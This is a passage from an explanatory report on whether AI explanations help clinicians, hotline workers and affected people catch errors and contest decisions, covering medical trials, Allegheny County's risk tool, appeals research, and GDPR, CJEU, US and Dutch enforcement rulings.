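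Other trials found little or no benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and only to 88.5 per cent when heatmaps were added. The review rated eight of its studies, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. The clinical results look much like the small average benefit in Haag's meta-analysis.

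An average can also hide large differences between clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The AI explained its estimates by showing similar parts of images from its training data. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days without AI to 15.7 with the AI's estimates and 14.3 when explanations were added, but the improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. The model alone was off by an average of 9.4 days.

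One participant agreed with the model on 49 per cent of images before seeing explanations and 98 per cent afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97 per cent to 69. Some made larger errors with explanations than without, and neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, so asking staff after a trial period might help a hospital identify who benefits. But with ten participants, a few unusual people could produce that pattern. Average confidence rose slightly, while trust either stayed the same or fell. Participants' comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

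These systems all read images, but doctors now also put questions to chatbots. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners a conversational AI to help them distinguish lung diseases such as early cancer and tuberculosis. The AI presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most and found decision trees least tiring, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. They were right 97.5 per cent of the time with the more reliable version of the AI and 95.5 per cent with the less reliable one, which left little room for any format to do better. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether explaining was better than not explaining.

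A trial can miss overreliance if the AI never makes a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports better diagnoses, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. By contrast, Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant prescribing in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' choices worse.

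### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Results like these support an argument by Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They doubt that explanations of individual predictions can reassure a doctor about a particular patient, and would rely instead on thorough internal and external validation. Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the same source as its training data, and external validation tests it on cases from elsewhere, such as another hospital.

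Part of the trouble is that doctors fill in what an explanation leaves out. If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will naturally assume the model used it. But the area might also contain a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark, which models have learned to associate with cancer. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap and warn that it can lead to confirmation bias.

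Validation doesn't depend on how a doctor reads a picture. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) describes the related argument that health professionals care more about whether information comes from a trustworthy source than about exactly how the source produced it.

The pneumonia model shows how validation could work better than a heatmap. Suppose a hospital tests such a model on 1,000 patients. It is right about 90 per cent of the 800 patients under 80, and it diagnoses pneumonia in all 200 older ones, only half of whom have it. Overall, the model is right about 82 per cent of patients, which might look acceptable. But if the hospital separates the results by age, it will see that the model is right about only half of the older patients. A doctor who sees a few such patients a week, each with a heatmap, would find this pattern much harder to spot.

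But the hospital has to think of checking age, and it is less likely to think of checking for rulers or ink marks. Explanations can help here. Chanda and colleagues used heatmaps to compare their system with an ordinary classifier trained without the dermatologists' labels. Their system was 81 per cent accurate and the ordinary one 80 per cent. But the heatmap values inside the mole were on average 35.9 times those outside it for their system, and only 4.1 times for the ordinary one. Accuracy on this test set would not have shown that the ordinary classifier gave more weight to the surrounding skin. The comparison assumes that the heatmaps are faithful, but the researchers could at least compare heatmaps for nearly 200 images before any doctor had to rely on one.

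Explanations sometimes help users find a system's faults too. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used AI to assess how far cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions, and they lost confidence in the system when the explanation exposed an error. But they couldn't use it to check how the system got from the lesions to the stage of the cancer. This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps only as far as a person can use it to verify the answer.

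Explanations may also help a doctor document her judgement. If the melanoma system lists grey patterns and she sees none, she can note that as her reason for disagreeing, and a colleague can later check the same image. Saving a heatmap in the patient's file would record what the system displayed but not why she followed its advice.

How much explanation a hospital should demand may depend on the alternatives. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024) reviews arguments that more serious decisions need more justification, and that a region with few specialists may reasonably accept less. A well-validated melanoma detector that gives no explanations could be better for a patient than a six-month wait for a dermatologist. It would be harder to justify in a clinic where a dermatologist is available and an explainable system performs just as well.

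### Overriding a faulty score in child welfare

Professionals can sometimes correct an AI without an explanation of its output. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely the county is to place a child outside the home or receive another report about them. If the predicted risk of placement is high enough, the tool marks an investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

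Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault had entered zeros for information that was in the county's records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The hotline workers paid attention to the tool. Before its introduction, they sent for investigation 58 per cent of the cases it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards 71 per cent. But they didn't follow it blindly. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of the cases whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15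 per cent of the second. So the hotline workers seem to have recognised real risk, rather than just guessing the correct score.

They were worse at overriding scores that were too high. Of the cases that the tool wrongly marked as mandatory, they still sent 57 per cent for investigation, compared with 66 per cent of all cases marked as mandatory. So they noticed some of the mistakes, but many families may have been investigated because of a database error.

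The workers could listen to the caller and look up the family's records themselves, which the fault had not affected. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff, who have always had a score, would do as well. Jabbour's clinicians also had other information, including symptoms and laboratory results, but still followed biased predictions, so independent evidence does not always stop people from following a faulty tool. The two studies differ too much to show why their results differed, since Jabbour's used written cases and De-Arteaga's used real ones, and the errors were of different kinds.

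The tool gave no explanations, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether they would have helped. Suppose the screen had listed "previous reports: 0" for a family that had five. A worker who knew the family's history would have noticed the error, but a busy one might have accepted the zero without opening the file. Without explanations, workers had good reason to keep checking the original records, and an employer who adds explanations should make sure workers still check them.

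### Who gets the blame?

If a professional overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong, people may judge her more harshly than if she had never used it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. According to Penn State, mock jurors were also less likely to hold a radiologist liable if she had agreed with the AI than if she had disagreed.

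AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* (2025) reports that jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. For example, if 20 of 1,000 brain scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, it flags 18 scans with a bleed and 98 scans without one. That makes 84 per cent of its warnings false. A juror who hears only that the AI flagged a scan may think the radiologist ignored an obvious warning. Hearing the error rate as well lets the juror see that radiologists have to dismiss most warnings.

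How a radiologist works with AI can also affect whether jurors blame them for a mistake. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 75 per cent of jurors found fault, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had looked twice. The mistake was the same in both versions, so jurors may have taken the second look as a sign of care. However, a second look takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy the AI.

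Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a physician who had accepted or rejected AI advice to give standard or nonstandard care. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow advice to give nonstandard care are probably safer from lawsuits than many expect. If doctors come to believe this, they will have a reason to accept advice they doubt.

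These experiments varied the AI's advice, its error rates or the doctor's response, but not whether the AI explained itself. An explanation could plausibly hurt the legal case of a doctor who disagrees with the AI. A red outline around the missed bleed would look damning in court, even if the same system had outlined dozens of healthy areas that week. But the outline could also help her if she had recorded why she thought the area was normal. Researchers could test this by showing mock jurors the same mistake with and without an outline, and with and without the doctor's note.

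Explanations could also shift blame from the company that built a model to the person who used it. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. If a biased model then harms a patient, the developer could argue that the doctor saw the heatmap and should have noticed the problem. Jabbour's results are strong evidence against this argument, because hundreds of clinicians had the same chance to notice a biased model and the heatmaps did not clearly help them.

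It would be fairer to ask who could realistically have found the fault. The developer of the pneumonia model could have compared its accuracy across age groups before selling it, and the hospital could have done the same with its own patients. In Allegheny County, hotline workers compensated for many wrong scores, but De-Arteaga and colleagues don't report that the workers discovered the fault behind them. Only someone with access to the tool's inputs could easily have traced it to the zeros. The law may require a human to review certain decisions. A doctor should still answer for failing to look at a scan, but not for a bias that shows up only across many patients.

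## Do explanations help affected people challenge a decision?

A doctor or loan officer sees an AI's output before acting on it. The patient or applicant usually hears about the decision afterwards, if at all, and has to persuade somebody to reopen it. To do that, she must learn that an AI system was involved, get the reason for the decision, recognise that something is wrong, find a place to complain, and reach a reviewer who can change the result.

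Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 people, and 70 per cent of those who reach each of the five steps get past it. About 17 people (100 × 0.7⁵) would get their decision changed. If a better explanation raised the share who recognise the mistake from 70 to 90 per cent, about 22 people would succeed. Most of the other 78 would fail at steps that the explanation didn't affect.

### Knowing that there is something to challenge

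Many people don't know that they have a right to human intervention when an automated system alone makes a decision with serious consequences for them. The research firm Invior surveyed 1,480 residents for the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which published the results a year later, in April 2026. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), 37 per cent didn't know about this right. Respondents knew their other rights better. For example, 81 per cent knew that they can have their data corrected or deleted.

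Actual awareness may be even lower. Invior's list included an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37 per cent believed it existed, so some of the 63 per cent who recognised the real right were probably guessing. Only 15 per cent of the people Invior invited completed the questionnaire, and they may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

People also can't use this right if they don't suspect that a system was involved, and an explanation in a refusal letter doesn't reach people who are never sent one. Invior described to respondents somebody who has been on a waiting list for social housing for years but never gets invited to a viewing, although others in the same position do. Only 36 per cent thought that an algorithm was a likely cause. This had happened to a man named Jason, who requested his data and discovered that software had miscalculated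 his income and excluded him.

In the same survey, 19 per cent said an organisation had made a decision against them without being able to explain why. Of these, 44 per cent complained to the organisation and 39 per cent didn't complain to anyone. Among those who didn't complain, 31 per cent didn't know they could, 27 per cent didn't know where or how, and 18 per cent saw no point. The reasons for not complaining come from only about 110 people, and some of the decisions may not have been automated. But someone who didn't know where to complain would have gained little from a fuller explanation, and a reviewer's address might have helped more.

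Some people complained without an explanation, so one isn't strictly necessary to start a challenge. But they would have had little to base their complaints on.

### Grounds for a complaint, or advice for next time

Instead of challenging a refusal, an applicant can try to get a different answer next time. Algorithmic recourse is a set of changes she could make that would lead the system to approve her. Researchers usually treat finding it as a problem of this form:

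choose x′ to minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve and x′ being reachable from x

Here x is her current set of inputs, x′ is the changed set, f is the model, and the cost measures how hard the change would be for her. The last condition excludes changes she can't make. For example, "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" may be a correct counterfactual explanation, but it gives her no recourse.

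This calculation takes the model and her file as given. To challenge the decision, she would have to dispute one of them or argue that the bank should not have used the model in her case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes contestation as backward-looking because it aims to alter a decision already made. Advice on how to qualify next year does not change the refusal.

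The same counterfactual can sometimes serve both purposes. Suppose Jason's letter had said he would have been invited to a viewing if he earned at least 2,000 euros a month. If he earned 2,300, he would know at once that the software had his income wrong. But the letter could instead have said that he would have been invited if he had been on the waiting list for two more years. That could be equally accurate about the software, and he might have waited two years because of somebody else's mistake. A program that searches for the easiest change won't necessarily mention the input that is wrong.

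A plain list of the recorded inputs is often better than a counterfactual for finding errors in the data. Jason needed to see the income figure recorded for him. If the list is long, a faithful feature attribution can show him which entries to check first.

*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) argues that people who want to challenge an outcome need justifications as well as descriptions of how the system works. For example, if a bank justifies its lending rule by saying that people with several debts default more often, an applicant who thinks the rule itself is unfair can ask whether this is also true of people whose debts are all student loans.

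Organisations have reasons to prefer recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that counterfactuals are attractive partly because a company can generate them without opening the black box. They also direct the applicant's attention to her own circumstances and away from the company's data and rules.

Applicants may like counterfactuals too. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), people compared several kinds of explanation in different situations. For a loan decision, a counterfactual about employment and income was among the most popular choices. But across all situations, counterfactuals ranked second worst for being sufficient and understandable, while the most complete explanations ranked highest. People imagining they need a loan may want to know how to get one, but a bank that chose explanations by popularity could make its own mistakes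 harder to find.

Recourse can also go out of date. If the applicant spends a year paying off her debts and the bank meanwhile changes its model, she may be refused again. The original explanation would still have been correct, because it was only about what would have changed the old decision.

### The value of being heard

People may value challenging a decision even if they lose. Research on procedural justice examines whether people think an authority treated them fairly, which is separate from whether they like the result. Clio's *Procedural Justice*, a guide from a company that sells software to lawyers, lists four elements: respect, trustworthy motives, neutrality and voice. Voice means a chance to ask questions and tell one's side of the story. People who feel they were treated fairly are more likely to accept a decision that goes against them.

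Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, ask why litigants should be able to contest AI that assists judges. One answer is that challenges correct errors. Another is that a court owes people the chance to respond, even if the response doesn't change the judgment. These two answers call for different kinds of explanation. To find an error, a litigant needs to know how the system handled her own case, so a general description is unlikely to be enough. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, offers only a general description and can't explain individual predictions.

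An explanation also doesn't give the affected person a hearing. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* points out that a decision-maker has to listen to both sides and be open to persuasion. A bank could send an applicant accurate reasons for refusing her and delete her reply unread. The reasons would be more useful if she could answer them before the refusal became final.

People who get a hearing may value it because it suggests a better decision. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered an AI judge less fair than a human one. Granting a hearing before the AI judge narrowed the gap, as did making its decisions easier to interpret. But the human judge's advantage seemed to depend more on how accurate and thorough people believed each judge to be than on whether they thought the litigant had been able to speak.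 If so, a court could make an AI judge seem fairer just by making it appear more thorough.

How well people understand a decision can also be only weakly related to how fair they think it is. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a pilot study, found that ratings of procedural fairness correlated strongly with the decision-maker's perceived trustworthiness (0.78) but not significantly with how understandable the explanation was (0.23). Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, reports an experiment with 929 people on how AI allocates resources, in which a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people found the system fair and trusted it.

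### Fewer appeals against which rulings?

If explanations make people feel fairly treated, they may also make people less likely to challenge a decision. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a test of this by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked (a process explanation), another got an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

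| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process) or 4.33 (outcome) |

These are large changes for a few lines of text, but the press release's headline, that people trust such decisions, overstates the result. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4, the explanations moved people from clear distrust to a roughly neutral view, and on average they still leaned towards an appeal.

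The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to a feeling of fair treatment. Respect was the strongest factor, accounting for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations show that the court respects people's need to understand. This is sensible, but a court can show respect without telling anyone whether the ruling is right.

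The two kinds of explanation also lowered the intention to appeal by similar amounts, 0.80 points for the process explanation and 0.93 for the outcome explanation. A process explanation describes how the AI works in general, so it can't show whether the AI made a mistake in this case. At most, it could give people reason to think that the AI's recommendations are usually sound. So most of the fall in the intention to appeal probably didn't come from people checking the ruling and finding it correct.

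The fall may mean that litigants who understand why they lost are deciding against hopeless appeals, which saves them money and leaves the court more time for other cases. But it may also mean that litigants with good cases are giving up because the explanation reassured them. The errors in their cases would then stand, and the court would lose a chance to discover faults that might affect other people.

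An average can't distinguish these readings. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are unsound, and half of all litigants appeal. After the court introduces explanations, the number of appeals falls from 500 to 400. This could happen in either of two ways:

| | Appeals against 900 sound rulings | Appeals against 100 unsound rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
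| Litigants become more selective | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Litigants appeal less in general | 360 | 40 | 400 |

In the second row, explanations prevent 130 pointless appeals and bring 30 more errors before a judge. In the third, they prevent 90 pointless appeals, but 10 more errors go unchallenged. The third row is an improvement only if avoiding nine pointless appeals is worth leaving one unsound ruling in place.

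To separate the two readings, researchers would have to vary whether the ruling is correct. They could give every participant the documents in a dispute over unpaid wages. For half of them, the AI would read the contract correctly, and for the other half it would get the starting date wrong. The researchers would then randomly choose who in each half receives an explanation. If explanations reduced appeals only against the correct ruling, they would be making people more selective. If they reduced appeals against both rulings equally, they would just be making people give up more often.

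The wording of the explanation would matter in this experiment. A faithful explanation would include the wrong date, which a participant with the contract in front of her could notice, while a plausible one might omit the date and cover only the general law on wages. It would also help to include a group that gets a polite paragraph with no information, as Eiband and colleagues did with their nutrition app, to see how much of the effect comes from courtesy alone.

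Such an experiment would need about four times as many participants to measure the difference between two falls as precisely as the Dublin researchers measured one. Like the original, it would also be limited because people who imagine losing a case don't face legal fees or deadlines, or get a lawyer's advice.

Courts may not collect this information either. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the justice system, found that evaluations cover efficiency and task performance well but give too little attention to fairness, comprehension and procedural legitimacy. If an evaluation measured only the court's workload, the fall from 500 appeals to 400 would look like a success in both rows.

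### What users do after a platform removes their post

Social media platforms remove so much content that researchers can study how people react to real decisions. On Reddit, volunteer moderators sometimes tell users why they removed a post. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) cites work by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) showing that these explanations can encourage users to stay active on the site. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites evidence that explanations also make users less likely to break the rules later.

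*Who, Why, and How* cautions that users who stay active may be following the rules or may have learned to get around them. Moderators may also explain their decisions more often to people who seem to have made an honest mistake, and they might have behaved better even without an explanation.

These findings are closer to recourse than to contestation, because they concern the user's next post rather than the one the moderator removed. Learning the rule is useful if the removal was justified. But if a moderator mistakes a joke for an insult and explains that the forum bans insults, the user may stop making jokes that the rules allow. Moderators would then remove fewer of her posts, and a researcher who counted removals would conclude that the explanation had worked.

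Many users get little information about decisions against them. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interviewee describes TikTok notices that mention only a violation of the community guidelines and include an appeal button, with no indication of what happens next. The user learns that a decision was made and where to challenge it, but she has to guess what she is supposed to have done.

Appeals often succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and that the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or about 50 million. The share of all moderation decisions that are wrong may be different, since people have more reason to appeal when they think they are right.

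Virkkunen (2026), answering a European Parliament question for the Commission, credits the law's safeguards, including clear explanations and appeal mechanisms, with restoring millions of pieces of content. But the law introduced explanations and appeals together, so we can't tell from the total how much content would have been restored if users could appeal but got no explanation.

A platform could test whether explanations help by giving randomly chosen users either a general notice or one that quotes the offending sentence and the exact rule, then comparing the number of reversals per 1,000 removals. The success rate of appeals would be a less reliable measure, because it can rise even when appeals correct fewer mistakes. In the table of court rulings, if a judge corrected every unsound ruling that reached her, the success rate would be 10 per cent without explanations, 20 per cent with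 selective litigants and 10 per cent with discouraged ones. Comparing these rates leads to the right conclusion. But if explanations cut appeals against sound rulings from 450 to 100, and against unsound ones from 50 to 30, the success rate would rise to 23 per cent even though the court corrected 20 fewer mistakes.

### Reaching somebody who can change the result

After an internal appeal fails, the user needs a reviewer outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body certified under the same EU law, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), people can also complain about content that a platform has left up. Someone who reported a threatening post may need to know why the platform didn't act as much as another user needs to know why a post was removed.

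The Centre's first report covered November 2024 to August 2025. According to Courthouse News, the Centre received nearly 10,000 complaints, more than 3,300 of them within its scope, and had issued over 1,500 rulings by the end of the summer. Reviewers sided with users in more than three quarters of those rulings. But only about 15% of complaints had led to a ruling by then, so the share of all complaints that had succeeded was much lower.

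Complaints have since increased, and Courthouse News reports that the Centre received more than 24,000 between April 2025 and March 2026. But by the Commission's figures, about 115 million internal appeals failed in two years, so hardly anyone takes a dispute to the Centre. One reason may be that users don't know they can. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) describes the Centre's criticism that platforms do little to inform users of their rights. A removal notice could include a link to an outside reviewer even if it gave no further reasons.

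Platforms also have to cooperate, and the Centre's rulings don't bind them. Dawn reports that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok often stalled and refused to engage with the Centre, which criticised YouTube in particular. Reviewers sometimes had to decide without hearing from the platform, so the share of rulings in users' favour may overstate how often platforms were wrong. Even a good explanation of a decision can't make a company answer a user's complaint or restore her account.

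A human reviewer inside the organisation has the power to change the result but might not use it. PPC Land reports that a consultation by the Dutch authority found that reviewers tend to defer to an algorithm's output instead of reconsidering it. The organisation could hide the refused applicant's score until the reviewer has judged the applicant's evidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest a similar delay for AI advice.

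A person who challenges a decision also needs to know what the reviewer did. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that when a human has the final say, the affected person has to understand how that human used the system's recommendation. An explanation of the score alone doesn't tell them this. If a loan officer writes only "reviewed and confirmed", an applicant who disputes a debt can't tell whether he checked it or just looked at the score again. She would have more to take to a court or an ombudsman if he had to record which documents he read, what he concluded about the debt and why he still refused the loan.

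## What must be explained by law, and what has enforcement shown?

A bank's legal duty to explain a refusal depends on where the applicant lives and, in the EU, on how much of the decision a human made. The law can give her four different things, and she may get one without the others.

| | What the loan applicant receives | Main EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement, before she applies, that a computer will decide | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 |
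| General logic | The kinds of data the bank uses and how much each usually counts | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 |
| Individual reasons | How the system got from her data to her refusal | GDPR, Article 15 |
| Human review | A person who considers her arguments and can change the result | GDPR, Article 22 |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. The bank must inform her on its own initiative under Articles 13 and 14, and must answer under Article 15 if she asks.

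### When a human signs the refusal

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant get a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

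According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a probability score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make or refuse a contract. The court was addressing a version of an argument the bank might make, that its system never decides anything because a loan officer signs every refusal. Without the ruling, the agency could have said that the lender made the decision, and the lender could have said that it knew only the score.

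"Strongly" has no numerical threshold, though. If the officer approves 2 of every 100 applicants who score below the cut-off, he is clearly drawing strongly on the score, but if he reads their files and approves 40, he probably isn't. In the second case, Article 22 may not apply, and the closer human review makes the applicant's right to learn how the score worked less certain, because the GDPR guarantees that right only for automated decisions.

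Article 86 of the AI Act, a separate EU law, partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if a human took part. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The EU has been phasing in the Act's rules on high-risk systems, so courts have so far ruled on explanations under the GDPR.

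### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The most important of these rulings is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment.

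The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The score suggested very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law, and that ruling became final.

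CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling. She sued again, and the second court sent several questions to the CJEU. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won, and left the second court to decide the case.

The answer gives people in her position a right to an explanation. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form she can understand. In effect, the law requires the explanation to be faithful. A readable paragraph about how credit scores usually work would not be enough, and the company cannot withhold the explanation because the model is complex.

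The CJEU also ruled that a company can't comply by just sending a complicated formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is short and clear enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be sufficient for a credit profile.

A counterfactual may not mention the input that is wrong, as with Jason's income. The GDPR addresses this problem in a different part of Article 15, which entitles the person to a copy of the data itself. She should therefore ask for both the copy and the explanation, so that she can see what the bank recorded about her and how it used that record.

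### Who checks whether the explanation is true?

The second Austrian court had also worried that companies could give false explanations without anyone noticing. An expert it had appointed said that CK needed to see her data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To check this information, she would also need a list of scores that the agency had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers.

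Such a list would contain other people's data, and the formula might be a trade secret. The CJEU decided that a company that objects on these grounds must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

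Rudin saw no technical solution to trade secrecy, but giving a court's expert access to the model is a legal one. The expert could test a counterfactual that CK would have to take on trust. The company could keep its formula from the public but would still risk being caught if it lied.

However, the arrangement is expensive. The Austrian court needed an expert to work out what one customer should have been told about a 10-euro contract. Most people turned down by a phone company will try another one rather than go to court.

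### What a good explanation should contain

On 21 April 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority published draft guidelines on explaining automated decisions and invited comments until 26 May. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of explanation. Organisations should always provide a general explanation, usually before the decision, covering the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. If the person asks, the organisation should also provide a specific explanation covering the data it used about her, how much each factor counted in her case, any intermediate scores, and how these led to the result.

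For complex models, the draft discusses feature attributions and counterfactuals. One example is the statement that the loan amount and the applicant's income "play an important role in this decision". That would be true of almost any loan refusal, and an applicant would not know from it whether to earn more, borrow less or dispute something on her file. The authority warns that organisations may need to add other information to such explanations, as they certainly would in this example.

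The draft recommends giving people a short overview first, with more detail for those who click through. It also cites an Amsterdam court's view that words such as "may" and "possibly" make an explanation unclear. Avoiding such words is a useful rule for refusal letters, because an applicant can check a statement like "we counted three debts", whereas "we may use information about your debts" only tells her what the bank is allowed to do.

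According to Hogan Lovells, the draft lets organisations limit an explanation to protect trade secrets or to stop people gaming the system. The organisation must identify a specific interest, not just a general worry, and tell the person that it has left something out and why. It must still give some explanation.

Under the division into general and specific explanations, people get the more useful specific one only if they ask for it, and the Dutch authority's survey found that many don't know their rights. An organisation could therefore satisfy the draft with an excellent specific explanation that hardly anyone requests. Including that explanation in the refusal letter would avoid this, and would cost little once the organisation had built the software to produce it.

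### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision, with no exception for complex models. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. Telling an applicant that she did not reach the lender's minimum score is not sufficient.

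But a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. "Number of open debts" can be a complete reason. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so a lender with a long list of factors has to select some. The commentary accepts several ways to do this, such as comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the minimum, or with all applicants.

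Suppose that the two groups have the following average points on the bank's scorecard. The totals include the 20 points that everyone starts with.

| | Income | Debts | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 40 | −15 | 4 | 49 |
| People who just passed | 45 | −13 | 8 | 60 |
| All applicants | 42 | −5 | 9 | 66 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she is 5 points behind on income, 4 on years in her job and 2 on debts. Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points behind on debts, 5 on years in her job and 2 on income. The commentary allows both methods, though they rank the factors in opposite order. The bank could list all three factors, but if there were twenty, the debt that isn't hers might be the first reason listed under one method and left out of the letter under the other.

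The Act gives her no right to have a human reconsider the refusal. If an error in her credit report caused the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute the error with the company that compiled the report. If the report is correct but the bank's rule is bad, she is entitled only to the reasons, unless the rule is discriminatory or otherwise unlawful.

California is adding rules similar to the EU's. From January 2027, businesses that let automated technology replace human judgement in significant decisions must tell people beforehand and explain the logic and the outcome on request. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the prohibition on fully automated decisions. It allows most of them but requires organisations to tell people about them and to let people respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

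### Uber's automatic suspensions

The largest fine so far over automated decisions was mainly about human review. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software temporarily suspended drivers if it detected signs of fraud or if customers rated them too low, and permanently removed them if their ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while they were suspended.

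Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples of what counted as suspected fraud. The system might flag a driver for seeming to take a detour to raise the fare, or to accept a trip without intending to complete it. A driver could have an innocent reason for either, such as a closed road, but no human considered this before the system suspended the account.

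The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and that it had not told drivers enough about them. The first finding would stand even if Uber had sent every driver a perfect explanation. If a message had named the trip, shown the detour on a map and stated the extra distance, the driver would have known exactly why he had lost his income, but the decision would still have been fully automated.

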